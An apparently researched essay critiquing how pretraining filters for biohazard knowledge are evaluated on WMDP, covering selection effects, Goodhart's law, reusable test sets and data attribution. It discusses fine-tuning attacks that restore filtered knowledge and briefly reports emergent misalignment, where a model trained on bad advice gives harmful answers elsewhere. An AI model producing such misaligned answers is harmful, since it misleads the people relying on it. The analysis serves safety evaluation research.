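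They used two versions of the test. The robust subset has 868 questions and excludes those that other models could answer from the options alone. The "cloze" version has 1,076 questions and leaves the options out of the prompt. A program instead calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and picks the most probable. Blind guessing gives 25% on both.

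| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |

For the strong filter, the chance-corrected scores are:

**robust multiple choice: (35.37 − 25) / (42.97 − 25) = 10.37 / 17.97 = 0.58**

**cloze: (24.44 − 25) / (36.34 − 25) = −0.56 / 11.34 = −0.05**

The strong filter removed about 42% of the model's above-chance performance on multiple choice and all of it on cloze, where the slightly negative value is well within sampling error. With this many questions, each ratio is uncertain by roughly 0.1. In another table in the same paper, the unfiltered and strongly filtered models score 43.20% and 34.68% on the robust subset, which would make the ratio 0.53.

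The filter therefore appears to have removed less than half of what WMDP tests when the model is scored on multiple-choice questions, but all of it when the model is scored on cloze. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain why some knowledge seems to survive only in that format. The filtered model may instead retain fragments of knowledge that are too weak to produce an answer unaided but strong enough to rule out one or two options. The cloze score is the better guide if the first explanation is right, but it overstates the filter's success if the second is. Either way, a near-chance cloze score doesn't establish how much the model still knows about WMDP's own topics.

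The fall in score is real, and unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions can't account for it. Filtering might have removed so many exam-like documents that the model no longer knew how to handle such questions, so the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on 98,764 multiple-choice exam documents, after screening them with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, but the unfiltered model still scored almost ten points higher (45.62% against 35.83%).

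The team also use the fall in the score to judge the filter. They write that a score near chance suggests the filter has high enough recall and removes enough proxy knowledge. They did not measure recall on the real training data, because labelling so many documents would have been too hard. The inference is sound for text that would help a model answer WMDP's questions, but not for other hazardous text, because the filter could leave all of that in place without changing the score.

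The tests of harmless knowledge have a gap in the same area, because the benign-biology score omits MMLU's virology and medical genetics exams. Omitting them makes sense if the aim is to measure knowledge that the filter should preserve. But reporting those two scores separately could have shown whether the filter affected more than the questions used to score it, since the exams date from 2020 and their questions don't come from WMDP.

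### More tests from the same papers

The study's main finding is that the filtered models still did worse on WMDP than the unfiltered model after the team tried to teach them what they had missed. This further training on the forget corpus ran for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens in all, and did improve the filtered models. Models protected by a method applied after ordinary training soon recovered their knowledge.

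Reusing the forget corpus makes this a demanding test because it gives an attacker the literature behind the questions. In the revised version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues check this by comparing the corpus with another source of hazardous text. They took 80,000 documents that their classifier scored as most hazardous in the final-stage data, and trained models on 150 million tokens of either these documents or forget papers. The forget papers raised the WMDP score more, especially on cloze questions.

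They take this to mean that their original attack was strong, which is right for WMDP. The result also reflects how close the forget corpus is to the benchmark. Token for token, a model learned less of what WMDP tests from the documents that the classifier rated most hazardous than from the forget papers. The kind of text may explain part of the difference, as the forget papers average about 6,200 tokens and the other documents about 1,900. But a hazard test on different topics might have reversed the order of the two collections.

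Resistance to this attack is little evidence of safety for hazards outside WMDP's topics, because if the filter left the relevant knowledge in the model, an attacker would not need to put it back.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget papers. They report that the filtered model did little better than chance on these questions unless it could read the abstract alongside the question. Because the questions were new, this is useful evidence that the filter did more than remove the answers to WMDP's 1,273 questions.

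The abstracts come from the forget corpus, and if the team drew them evenly, about three-quarters belong to papers that had also supplied keywords. The result is therefore not evidence about new topics. A model could score equally badly on both question sets and still answer many questions correctly about a hazard that the corpus doesn't cover.

Later researchers have kept the same pairing of corpus and questions. *Bergson* (2026) demonstrates software for tracing a model's abilities to its training text. In the demonstration, the strongly filtered model is trained further on a mixture that is 85% forget corpus, then scored on the robust WMDP questions.

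### The case for the design

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a real deployment would need a careful definition of which knowledge is acceptable, and that they instead used performance on WMDP's biology questions as their target. They mainly wanted to know whether filtering can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a model, and whether the model then resists efforts to teach it that knowledge. To find out, an experimenter needs text that represents the chosen knowledge and questions that test it, and it helps if the two match.

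They also limited how much they tuned the filter. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage, and they write that more optimisation might have improved the results but would have increased the risk of overfitting. Tuning less limits how closely the filter could fit its WMDP-derived labels, but it doesn't affect the labels' topics, which the team had fixed before any tuning was possible.

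The best argument for the filter is its breadth. Its blocklist, which used keywords from 15,231 papers, flagged about 34.5 million of some 410 million pretraining documents. A filter that removed only documents closely resembling WMDP's source papers would have deleted far fewer.

Even the weak filter, which uses a classifier, removed documents that had little to do with weapons, including an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The team expect that better filters could avoid many such errors. However, an imprecise filter can help guard against overfitting, because it may also delete text about hazards that nobody thought to test.

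Whether it does so depends on which extra pages the filter deletes. Deleting many pages about COVID-19 broadens the filter's coverage of viruses, a subject WMDP already covers heavily.

### Other biological hazards

The blocklist suggests which other hazards the strong filter would catch. A laboratory paper on almost any infectious disease is likely to contain two terms from the list, even if they are only the names of common enzymes, cells or immune responses. Much toxin research that uses standard molecular biology probably does too. The filter should therefore have removed a fair amount of scientific literature unrelated to WMDP's questions.

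Llama was instructed to supply terms that are rare outside science, so a farming manual, historical account or practical guide could describe something dangerous in everyday language without using any of them. The blocklist could also miss technical papers on hazards with their own vocabulary, such as crop diseases, if those papers share few terms with the forget corpus. The weak filter may keep still more hazardous text, because its final-stage classifier could restore papers that the blocklist had flagged.

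The model scores don't show the net effect of these possibilities. Suppose WMDP's topics make up half of the biological hazard by importance, and the measured reduction holds evenly across that half. The cloze result would then mean that the strong filter removed all of the tested half, so the true reduction would be between 50% and 100%, depending on how much of the untested half it removed. The robust multiple-choice result would mean that it removed 42% of the tested half, so the true reduction would be between 21% and 71%. Nothing else in the experiment narrows either range, because the fine-tuning attack and the additional quiz use the same topics.

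The team withheld the deleted documents as a precaution, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for hazards in the text that the filter kept or removed. But they released the filtered and unfiltered models, so biosecurity specialists could test both with questions about other hazards, topic by topic, without retraining either one.

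## Choosing filters and thresholds by the benchmark score

A developer can fit a filter to a benchmark even if the filter's keywords and labels contain nothing from the benchmark's questions. This happens if they make several versions of the filter, train a model on the data each version leaves, and keep the version whose model scores lowest on the hazard questions. The score is then no longer an independent check of the filter, because the developer used the same questions to choose it.

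### WMDP's role in Anthropic's study

The filtering study by Chen and colleagues is a useful case because they probably didn't use WMDP to train the filter itself. They fine-tuned a small language model (trained it further) on text labelled harmful or harmless. They mention WMDP only as a source of test material, but they used that material at several points.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. They tried six classification methods and scored all except the list of dangerous names, which was meant to catch only some kinds of harm, on these documents. The prompted large model narrowly beat the fine-tuned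 small one.

A classifier scores well on this test if it recognises WMDP's topics. Recognising other hazards doesn't raise its score, because the test set contains no documents about them. The labels also depend on where a question came from, regardless of what the answer says. An answer about which viral vectors work in non-dividing cells would be labelled harmful, although gene therapists routinely learn this, and a classifier that let it through would score lower.

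Running the large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so the fine-tuned classifier scanned everything. The team tested three filters: the classifier alone, the classifier with the list of names flagging further documents in parallel, and the classifier followed by the prompted large model. For each, they trained models at several thresholds and compared accuracy on WMDP with accuracy on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The classifier test set also drew on these two question sets.

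Adding the list of names did not consistently improve results, and adding the prompted model slightly raised the hazard score, so the team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. In the team's main result, filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the WMDP score from 33.7±0.4% to 30.8±0.4% without significantly lowering scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge.

Besides the artificial style of the test documents, Chen and colleagues suggest a second reason the prompted model made a poor filter. Harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. A difference in topics is an unlikely explanation, since both tests start from the same questions. The two-step design may also have contributed. If the large model only reviewed documents the small one had flagged, it could put documents back but not remove more.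 The slight rise may be noise, but even no effect is a poor result for the classifier with the highest F1 score.

### How much luck the best score contains

Any score is partly luck. A model may happen to do badly on the test's particular questions, or a training run may happen to produce a model with less knowledge than usual. A developer who compares several filters and reports the lowest score is likely to pick one whose score was lowered by luck. This selection effect is also called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize's value.

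If *k* filters are equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then on average:

**overstatement = σ × E_k**

*E_k* is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is 1.54. With noise of 0.4 points, the best of ten equally good thresholds would look about 0.62 points better than it is. Subtracting that from the reported fall of 2.9 points leaves 2.28 points, which is a reduction of 26% of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, instead of 33%.

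| Filters compared | Overstatement, noise 0.4 | Reduction left | Overstatement, noise 0.8 | Reduction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 points | 29% | 0.68 points | 26% |
| 10 | 0.62 points | 26% | 1.23 points | 19% |
| 30 | 0.82 points | 24% | 1.63 points | 15% |
| 100 | 1.00 points | 22% | 2.01 points | 10% |

These figures are only illustrations, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many thresholds they ran or what ±0.4 means. But selection can't account for the whole drop, because with noise of 0.4 points, a developer would need to try trillions of useless filters before expecting one to score 2.9 points too low by chance.

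The formula probably overstates the effect for thresholds on a single classifier. A filter with a threshold of 0.90 deletes everything that one with a threshold of 0.95 deletes, so the resulting models learn from similar data. They also answer the same questions, so some of the noise in their scores is shared. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of *r*, the effect is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.31 points. Thresholds also differ in quality, since a lower one removes more hazardous text. If one threshold is several points better than the rest, it will score highest despite the noise, and its score needs little correction.

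However, the team also wanted a threshold that preserved useful abilities. Choosing on both grounds favours a threshold where the hazard score was low and the useful scores were high partly by chance, so the filter can look more effective and less damaging to useful abilities than it is. The mathematics results were noisy enough that filtering seemed to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. Readers can make some allowance for this because Chen and colleagues plotted the results at all their thresholds, not only the one behind the headline result.

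### What ±0.4 could mean

The ±0.4 probably describes something other than the standard error from having a limited number of questions, such as an average over several passes through the questions with different worked examples in the prompt, or the spread between several training runs. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, that standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At an accuracy of 33.7%, it is 0.78 points on all 3,668 questions in the current WMDP and would be 1.15 points on the biology and chemistry questions alone. Reducing it to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 questions.

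If a model scores low because of luck in the questions, it has more hazardous knowledge than its score suggests. If the luck was in the training, the model really does have less, but another model trained with the same filter will probably have more. A developer can correct for luck in the questions with little extra computation by choosing the threshold on half of them and reporting the score on the other half. To check for luck in the training, they have to repeat it with a different random seed, the number that sets things like the order of the data.

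*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning experiment, changing only the seed, and found that scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error expected for a benchmark of that size. Pretraining may behave differently, but if the true noise in the Anthropic scores were 0.8 points, the best of ten equally good thresholds would look 1.23 points better than it is.

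### Selection effects on language benchmarks

Nobody has published a measurement of the selection effect for hazard filters, but several teams have measured it elsewhere. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the top-ranked models on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

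The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good filters whose models score around 31%, with chance errors that are independent between models. Keeping the overstatement below half a point would take about 20,000 questions, more than five times as many as WMDP has, though fewer would be enough if the models' errors were strongly correlated. Making the questions private would not help, as Xu and colleagues point out, because the error comes from sampling and would arise even if no developer had seen the test.

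Overfitting is much worse with small question sets. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied automated loops in which a language model proposes changes and a set of questions determines which changes to keep. After 19 rounds, the loops' measured gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Developers who tune a filter topic by topic would face the same problem, since WMDP has only 20 questions on reconnaissance in cybersecurity and 15 on avoiding detection in chemistry.

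The effect can also reverse a decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had programs search for better prompts for 11 models answering mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method, partly because the reference value averages over several prompts instead of picking one. With random search in mathematics, using the winner's score led to the right conclusion in only 21 of 44 cases about whether the search had beaten the default prompt. They propose fixing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting the questions at random, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them.

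Selection can go unnoticed if developers publish only their best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes on pairs of answers, and for a time it let some companies test several versions privately and publish one. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. A developer who trains ten filtered models and reports only the best has the same kind of advantage, and outsiders can't correct for it without knowing about the other nine.

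Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) take a more favourable view of such tuning in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, each time choosing the best of 30 training settings on either the test set or separate data. On three language tasks, choosing on the test set raised the models' average scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points. But when every model had this advantage, only two of 40 changed rank, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark. When each model had it alone, 18 of the 40 overtook a competitor.

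By analogy, comparing two filters may be fair if both were tuned on WMDP, but not if only one was. A fair comparison helps a researcher who wants to know which filtering method works better. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how much dangerous knowledge is left, which a correct ranking doesn't measure.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns usually break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, three of which apply directly to filters.

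In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high value of the measure also selects for error. The error can be random noise, as with the lucky threshold, or it can be the coverage gap, which arises when a filter works better on the topics that have the most questions. Suppose ten filters remove the same share of the whole hazard, but their coverage gaps vary with a standard deviation of five points. The filter with the best score will look 1.54 × 5, or about 7.7 points, better than the average filter. No number of new questions on the same topics would reduce this advantage, because it comes from what the filter deletes. Repeated selection by score can thus fit a filter to WMDP's topics even if the filter was trained on data unrelated to WMDP.

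Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the usual relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among ordinary models, WMDP scores and dangerous knowledge tend to rise together because both depend on the model's knowledge of biology. A filtered model that is good at general biology but near chance on WMDP is unlike the models in which that pattern was observed. Once accuracy falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing, a stricter threshold can remove more knowledge without changing the score, so any remaining differences in score between thresholds are mostly noise.

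Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a factor that affects the measure but not the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training chatbots. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are longer, but rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no more informative. A filter would have a similar effect if it deleted large numbers of exams and quizzes. The model might then do worse on multiple-choice questions about weapons but still be able to explain the same facts in conversation. This probably did not happen at Anthropic, because MMLU also consists of multiple-choice questions and the filtered model's score on it did not drop significantly.

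The fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, requires someone with different aims, such as a developer who has to show a regulator a low score but would prefer to keep all the useful data.

The harm from selection depends on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large errors are not very rare. If most filters have coverage gaps of a few points but one deletes almost exactly the tested topics, a search through enough filters will find that one, even if it removes less of the whole hazard than the average filter. Gaps are limited because no filter can remove more than all of a topic, but a gap of 30 or 40 points would be enough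 to rank a weak filter first.

### When each trial depends on the last

In practice a developer may look at the results, notice that the model still answers questions about viral vectors, add some terms to the blocklist and train again. This is harder to account for than a choice among ten thresholds set in advance. Statisticians call it adaptive data analysis, meaning that each step depends on what earlier steps found in the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why it breaks the usual statistical guarantees. A test set gives a fair estimate because the filter being tested is independent of it, and the filter loses that independence when the developer revises it in response to its last score.

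Suppose a developer scores one filtered model on WMDP's 3,668 questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that the score is within 2.2 points of what the model would get on unlimited similar questions. For 30 filters fixed in advance, the margin that holds for all the scores at once is 3.1 points. Now suppose the developer instead designs ten filters one at a time, each in response to the earlier scores, and each score can take 100 different values. The tenth filter could then be any of 100⁹ (a billion billion) possibilities, depending on the nine earlier scores. Although the developer trains only ten models, a margin that covers all these possibilities widens to about 8 points.

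These are worst cases, and ordinary errors are much smaller, but someone can exploit a test set on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which entrants submit yes-or-no answers and see their scores. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would get about 61% right on the leaderboard, by a standard approximation, but only 50% on new questions, because the answers are random.

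The more information about a test goes into a filter, the more closely the filter can fit that test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Arora and Zhang (2021) to estimate overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to reconstruct a model, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned from the test. Choosing among 30 filters takes less than five bits, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 options. Using test scores to decide whether to keep each of 6,178 blocklist terms could take up to 6,178 bits. By this standard, editing a keyword list against the benchmark is a much more serious form of tuning than picking a threshold.

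Adaptive tuning is limited by the compute needed to train a new model for every round. Small trial models need less compute, but a threshold chosen with them may be wrong for a large model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In their largest model, hiding medical tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000.

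### Reusable test sets

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people consult a test set many times without overfitting to it. For hazard filters, the developer could hold one set of questions and an independent organisation another, both drawn at random from the same pool. When the developer submits a model, the organisation would compare its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the organisation would confirm that and reveal nothing else. If they are far apart, it would release a score with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added.

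The developer learns very little about the private questions as long as the filter is not overfitted, so the same set can be reused many times. For a set of n questions, the permitted number of checks grows exponentially with n, provided that no more than roughly n² of them detect overfitting. WMDP can't serve as the private set, since anyone can download it. Both sets have to come from the same pool, so they would cover the same topics. The method therefore protects against fitting the questions but does not close the coverage gap.

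Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects a leaderboard by releasing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants can't learn from small fluctuations. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, its error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack can grow with √(*k*/*n*). When Blum and Hardt reran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed.

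One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. It takes the difference between two models' results on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions. If two filtered models had similar overall scores but exactly one of them was right on 20% of WMDP's 3,668 questions, the margin would be √0.2 / √3,668, or about 0.74 points. The 2.9-point fall reported by Chen and colleagues is well above that. Many of the differences between neighbouring thresholds are probably below it, and a developer following this rule would have no reason based on the hazard score to prefer one of those thresholds to another.

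The Ladder's guarantee applies to a single score, but filter developers want low hazard scores and high scores on everything else. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that using several criteria can weaken the guarantee. A new model may be the best so far on some weighting of the criteria without being the best on any one of them, so there are many more occasions to release information. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the level needed for unrestricted adaptive testing.

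Allouah and Duchi tested this with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the attacker saw the results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, it falsely reached first place in 95% of trials on average, against 49% when it saw only new records in the overall score. Their attacks used thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Chen and colleagues tracked six criteria (the hazard score and five useful abilities), which is within the range tested, but they had to pretrain a model for each data point, so they must have made far fewer attempts.

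### Why heavily reused tests have held up

The main reply to these worries is that heavy reuse of test sets has done surprisingly little damage in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test came with a gain of 1.7 points on a new version, and each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.1, although researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for Kaggle's competitions, where rankings on the public leaderboards predicted rankings on private data well even though entrants could consult the public ones repeatedly.

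One explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. The image study adds that standard training methods produce a limited range of models, which leaves less room to fit a test by accident. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) similarly argues that reuse does less harm when the competing models resemble each other. All three would apply to a developer who tries a few thresholds on one classifier, but less well to one who repeatedly rewrites a keyword list after reading the questions that the model still gets right.

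In the image results, reuse could also have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not have changed the rankings or the slopes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule this out. A constant error matters little in image recognition, because people mostly want to know which model is better, but on a hazard test it would make every filtered model look safer than it is.

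In the same study, the choice of test material had a much clearer effect than reuse. The team made three new ImageNet test sets of correctly labelled photographs, all drawn from one pool. The sets differed in how readily people had matched each photograph to its label, and average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. If a change that small can affect scores this much, a hazard test with a different selection of topics could give a filter a very different score, even if its developer had trained only one model and never tuned anything.

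## Ranking training data by its effect on the benchmark

A developer can fit a filter to a benchmark indirectly, through seed documents and thresholds, or directly, by estimating how much each document or token helps the model answer the benchmark's questions and deleting whatever helps most. The questions determine the ranking, so nobody has to decide what counts as hazardous. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, which is to find the pretraining examples "that transfer most effectively to downstream harmful capability evaluations".

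### How data attribution works

Data attribution methods estimate how a model would change if it were trained without a given document. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for each document, which is impossible for billions of documents.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example *i* a weight *w_i*, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Training with a given set of weights produces a model, and a measurement of that model produces a number, *L*. For a hazard filter, *L* would be the model's loss on the benchmark questions, which is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. The method calculates how fast *L* would change if the weight of one example moved slightly away from 1. This rate, ∂*L*/∂*w_i*, is the example's influence. It is negative for a helpful example, since more weight on that example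 lowers the loss. To predict the effect of deleting a set *S* of examples, the method adds up their influences:

**predicted rise in loss = − Σ ∂L/∂w_i, over all examples i in S**

MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom introduce, computes the exact rate by working backwards through every step of training. Older methods, called influence functions, use only the finished model. They compare the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters with the direction that would improve the answers, and correct for the curvature of the loss. The simplest methods leave out this correction.

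The software paper *Bergson* compares four methods on a small language model, checking their predictions against 400 retrained copies. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for an approximation of MAGIC that needs less compute, 0.26 for a standard influence function, and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses its calculations to handle very large training sets. But MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and developers must repeat that computation for each separate measurement. They can avoid repeating it by averaging all the benchmark questions into one measurement.

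Averaging brings in the benchmark's mix of topics. With *b_t* again as the share of questions on topic *t*:

**score of document i = Σ b_t × (how much it helps with topic t)**

More accurate attribution can make this kind of overfitting worse. In the earlier example with four topics, half of the questions were about A, a tenth were about C and none were about D. A document about C would have to help with its own topic five times as much as a document about A to get the same score. A document that helped only with D would score zero, however dangerous it was. A keyword filter might still delete it because it shares some vocabulary with documents about A, but a filter based on accurate attribution scores would keep it.

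### The Bergson experiment

The *Bergson* team at EleutherAI tried this on WMDP in June 2026. They further trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% from the forget corpus and the rest from the data for the final stage of the model's original training. They then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's performance on the robust WMDP biology questions, in multiple-choice form.

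To check the scores, they repeated the training without the 10% of tokens scored as most helpful, and again without a random 10%. Removing the top-scored tokens raised the loss by 0.062, about 20 times the 0.003 increase from removing random tokens.

The ranking clearly identified tokens that mattered, but the effect was small in absolute terms. If the loss is the usual one (the average negative natural log of the probability given to the right answer), a rise of 0.062 means this probability typically fell by about 6%, for example from 40% to 37.6%. The team did not report the change in accuracy or how much the extra training had lowered the loss before the deletion was tested, so the share of the learning that the deletion prevented is unknown.

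They describe only one set of questions, so they apparently measured the loss on the same questions they had used to score the tokens. That is a fair test of the software, which is supposed to predict how deletions affect a chosen measurement. It would be a circular test of a hazard filter, because the model might have done as well as before on any other questions.

This is a real possibility for two reasons. Some of the WMDP questions came from papers in the forget corpus, so some top-scored tokens may come from the sentences that contain the answers. The final-stage data also contained a lot of instructional text, so some high-scoring tokens may have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

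The team suggest the most exact methods for filtering biosecurity knowledge, and a sample configuration in their paper ranks data in a general pretraining mixture by its effect on WMDP's biology questions. A developer who filtered data this way could not then use WMDP to measure how much of the hazard the filter had removed.

### Scoring on some questions and testing on others

Another EleutherAI study did separate the two kinds of questions, though for behaviour instead of knowledge. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 unrelated questions ten times each. Another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned.

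When they removed the 20% of examples with the most influence on those answers and retrained the model, the rate fell to about 40%. It barely changed when they instead removed a random 20% or the 20% that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated most harmful.

The rankings did not depend much on the exact questions. Scores based on 22 of the 44 questions worked about as well as scores based on all 44, although the team tested on the full set, so half of the test questions had also been used for scoring. The team also sorted the questions into three categories (everyday advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety) and scored the training examples with one category at a time. The rankings still predicted misalignment in the other two categories, and using the matching category gave only a small advantage.

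This is good evidence that attribution need not overfit to the questions it is based on. But emergent misalignment is by definition a behaviour that spreads between subjects, so the same examples should matter for all three categories. By contrast, facts about one family of viruses may do little to help a model answer questions about a toxin, in which case a ranking based on questions about the viruses would miss the text about the toxin.

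### Choosing data to raise benchmark scores

Researchers know much more about the reverse procedure, choosing training data to raise benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR converts the questions and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives a document a high score if it is among the closest matches to at least one question. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict these scores, runs it on the whole collection, and keeps the top 10% of the text.

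The study used ten standard benchmarks, called Core, and 39 others, called Noncore. It compared models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens selected from the same pool. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter for general quality.

| How the data was chosen | Average on Core | Average on Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| To match Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
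| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Matching the data to Core raised the Core average by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered the Noncore average by 2.1 points. The matched data ranked first on Core and last on Noncore, which the study describes as an example of Goodhart's law. A developer who looked only at Core would have concluded that the matched data was better overall.

The trade-off was much larger when BETR targeted one benchmark at a time, in models trained on a tenth as much text. Accuracy on MMLU was 53.0% when BETR targeted MMLU, 48.1% when it targeted ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 27.7% when it targeted WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Chance on MMLU is 25%, so data matched to ARC-Easy produced 83% of the above-chance accuracy that data matched to MMLU did, and data matched to WinoGrande produced 10%. The effect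 of matched data on another benchmark therefore depends heavily on how closely the two benchmarks' subjects are related.

Holding back questions from the same benchmark would not have revealed this. Models averaged 62.4 on Core when BETR ranked documents by similarity to the benchmarks' test questions, and 62.3 when it used separate training questions from the same benchmarks. If hazard filters behave similarly, unused WMDP questions would overstate their performance almost as much as the questions already used.

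*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration with a cruder method. Kim and colleagues kept the 20% of documents whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks, and also tested the models on four benchmarks they had not targeted. For 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on one of the two data sources, accuracy on the targeted tests was 2.7 points higher than with randomly chosen documents. On the untargeted tests it was 0.8 points higher, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The untargeted tests resembled the targeted ones in vocabulary about as much as the targeted ones resembled each other. Kim and colleagues call their gains an upper bound, because they knew the target in advance.

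They also ran BETR on the same seven targets. It raised the targeted scores in all four set-ups, but the average on the other tests was 3.1 to 5.2 points lower than with random selection. Most of that loss came from one test, LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. The size of the side effects thus depends on the selection method and on which other tests a researcher includes.

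### Why removal may work differently

These studies support the idea that text matched to a benchmark affects scores on that benchmark more than scores on others. For several reasons, their numbers do not carry over to hazard filters.

BETR keeps only a tenth of the text, so part of the loss on untargeted tests comes from deleting text that would have helped with them. A hazard filter usually deletes less than a tenth and leaves most text on other subjects. If the developer replaces the deleted documents with others that cover hazards outside WMDP, a filter matched to WMDP could make the model better at those hazards, as simply reversing the BETR result would imply, but the effect would probably be small.

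*Simfluence* (2023) notes that many training examples carry similar information, so their effects don't simply add up. Suppose 50 documents contain the same fact. Adding any one of them could teach the fact to a model that had seen none, but deleting any one changes almost nothing while the other 49 remain. Each document therefore has an influence near zero, and a filter that deletes only documents with high influence scores may keep all 50. *Simfluence* cites earlier work showing that influence estimates systematically understate the effect of removing groups of examples.

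In the bad-advice experiments, training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295 of them, was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment. Removing the most influential 20%, about 1,180 examples, lowered the rate by only five points.

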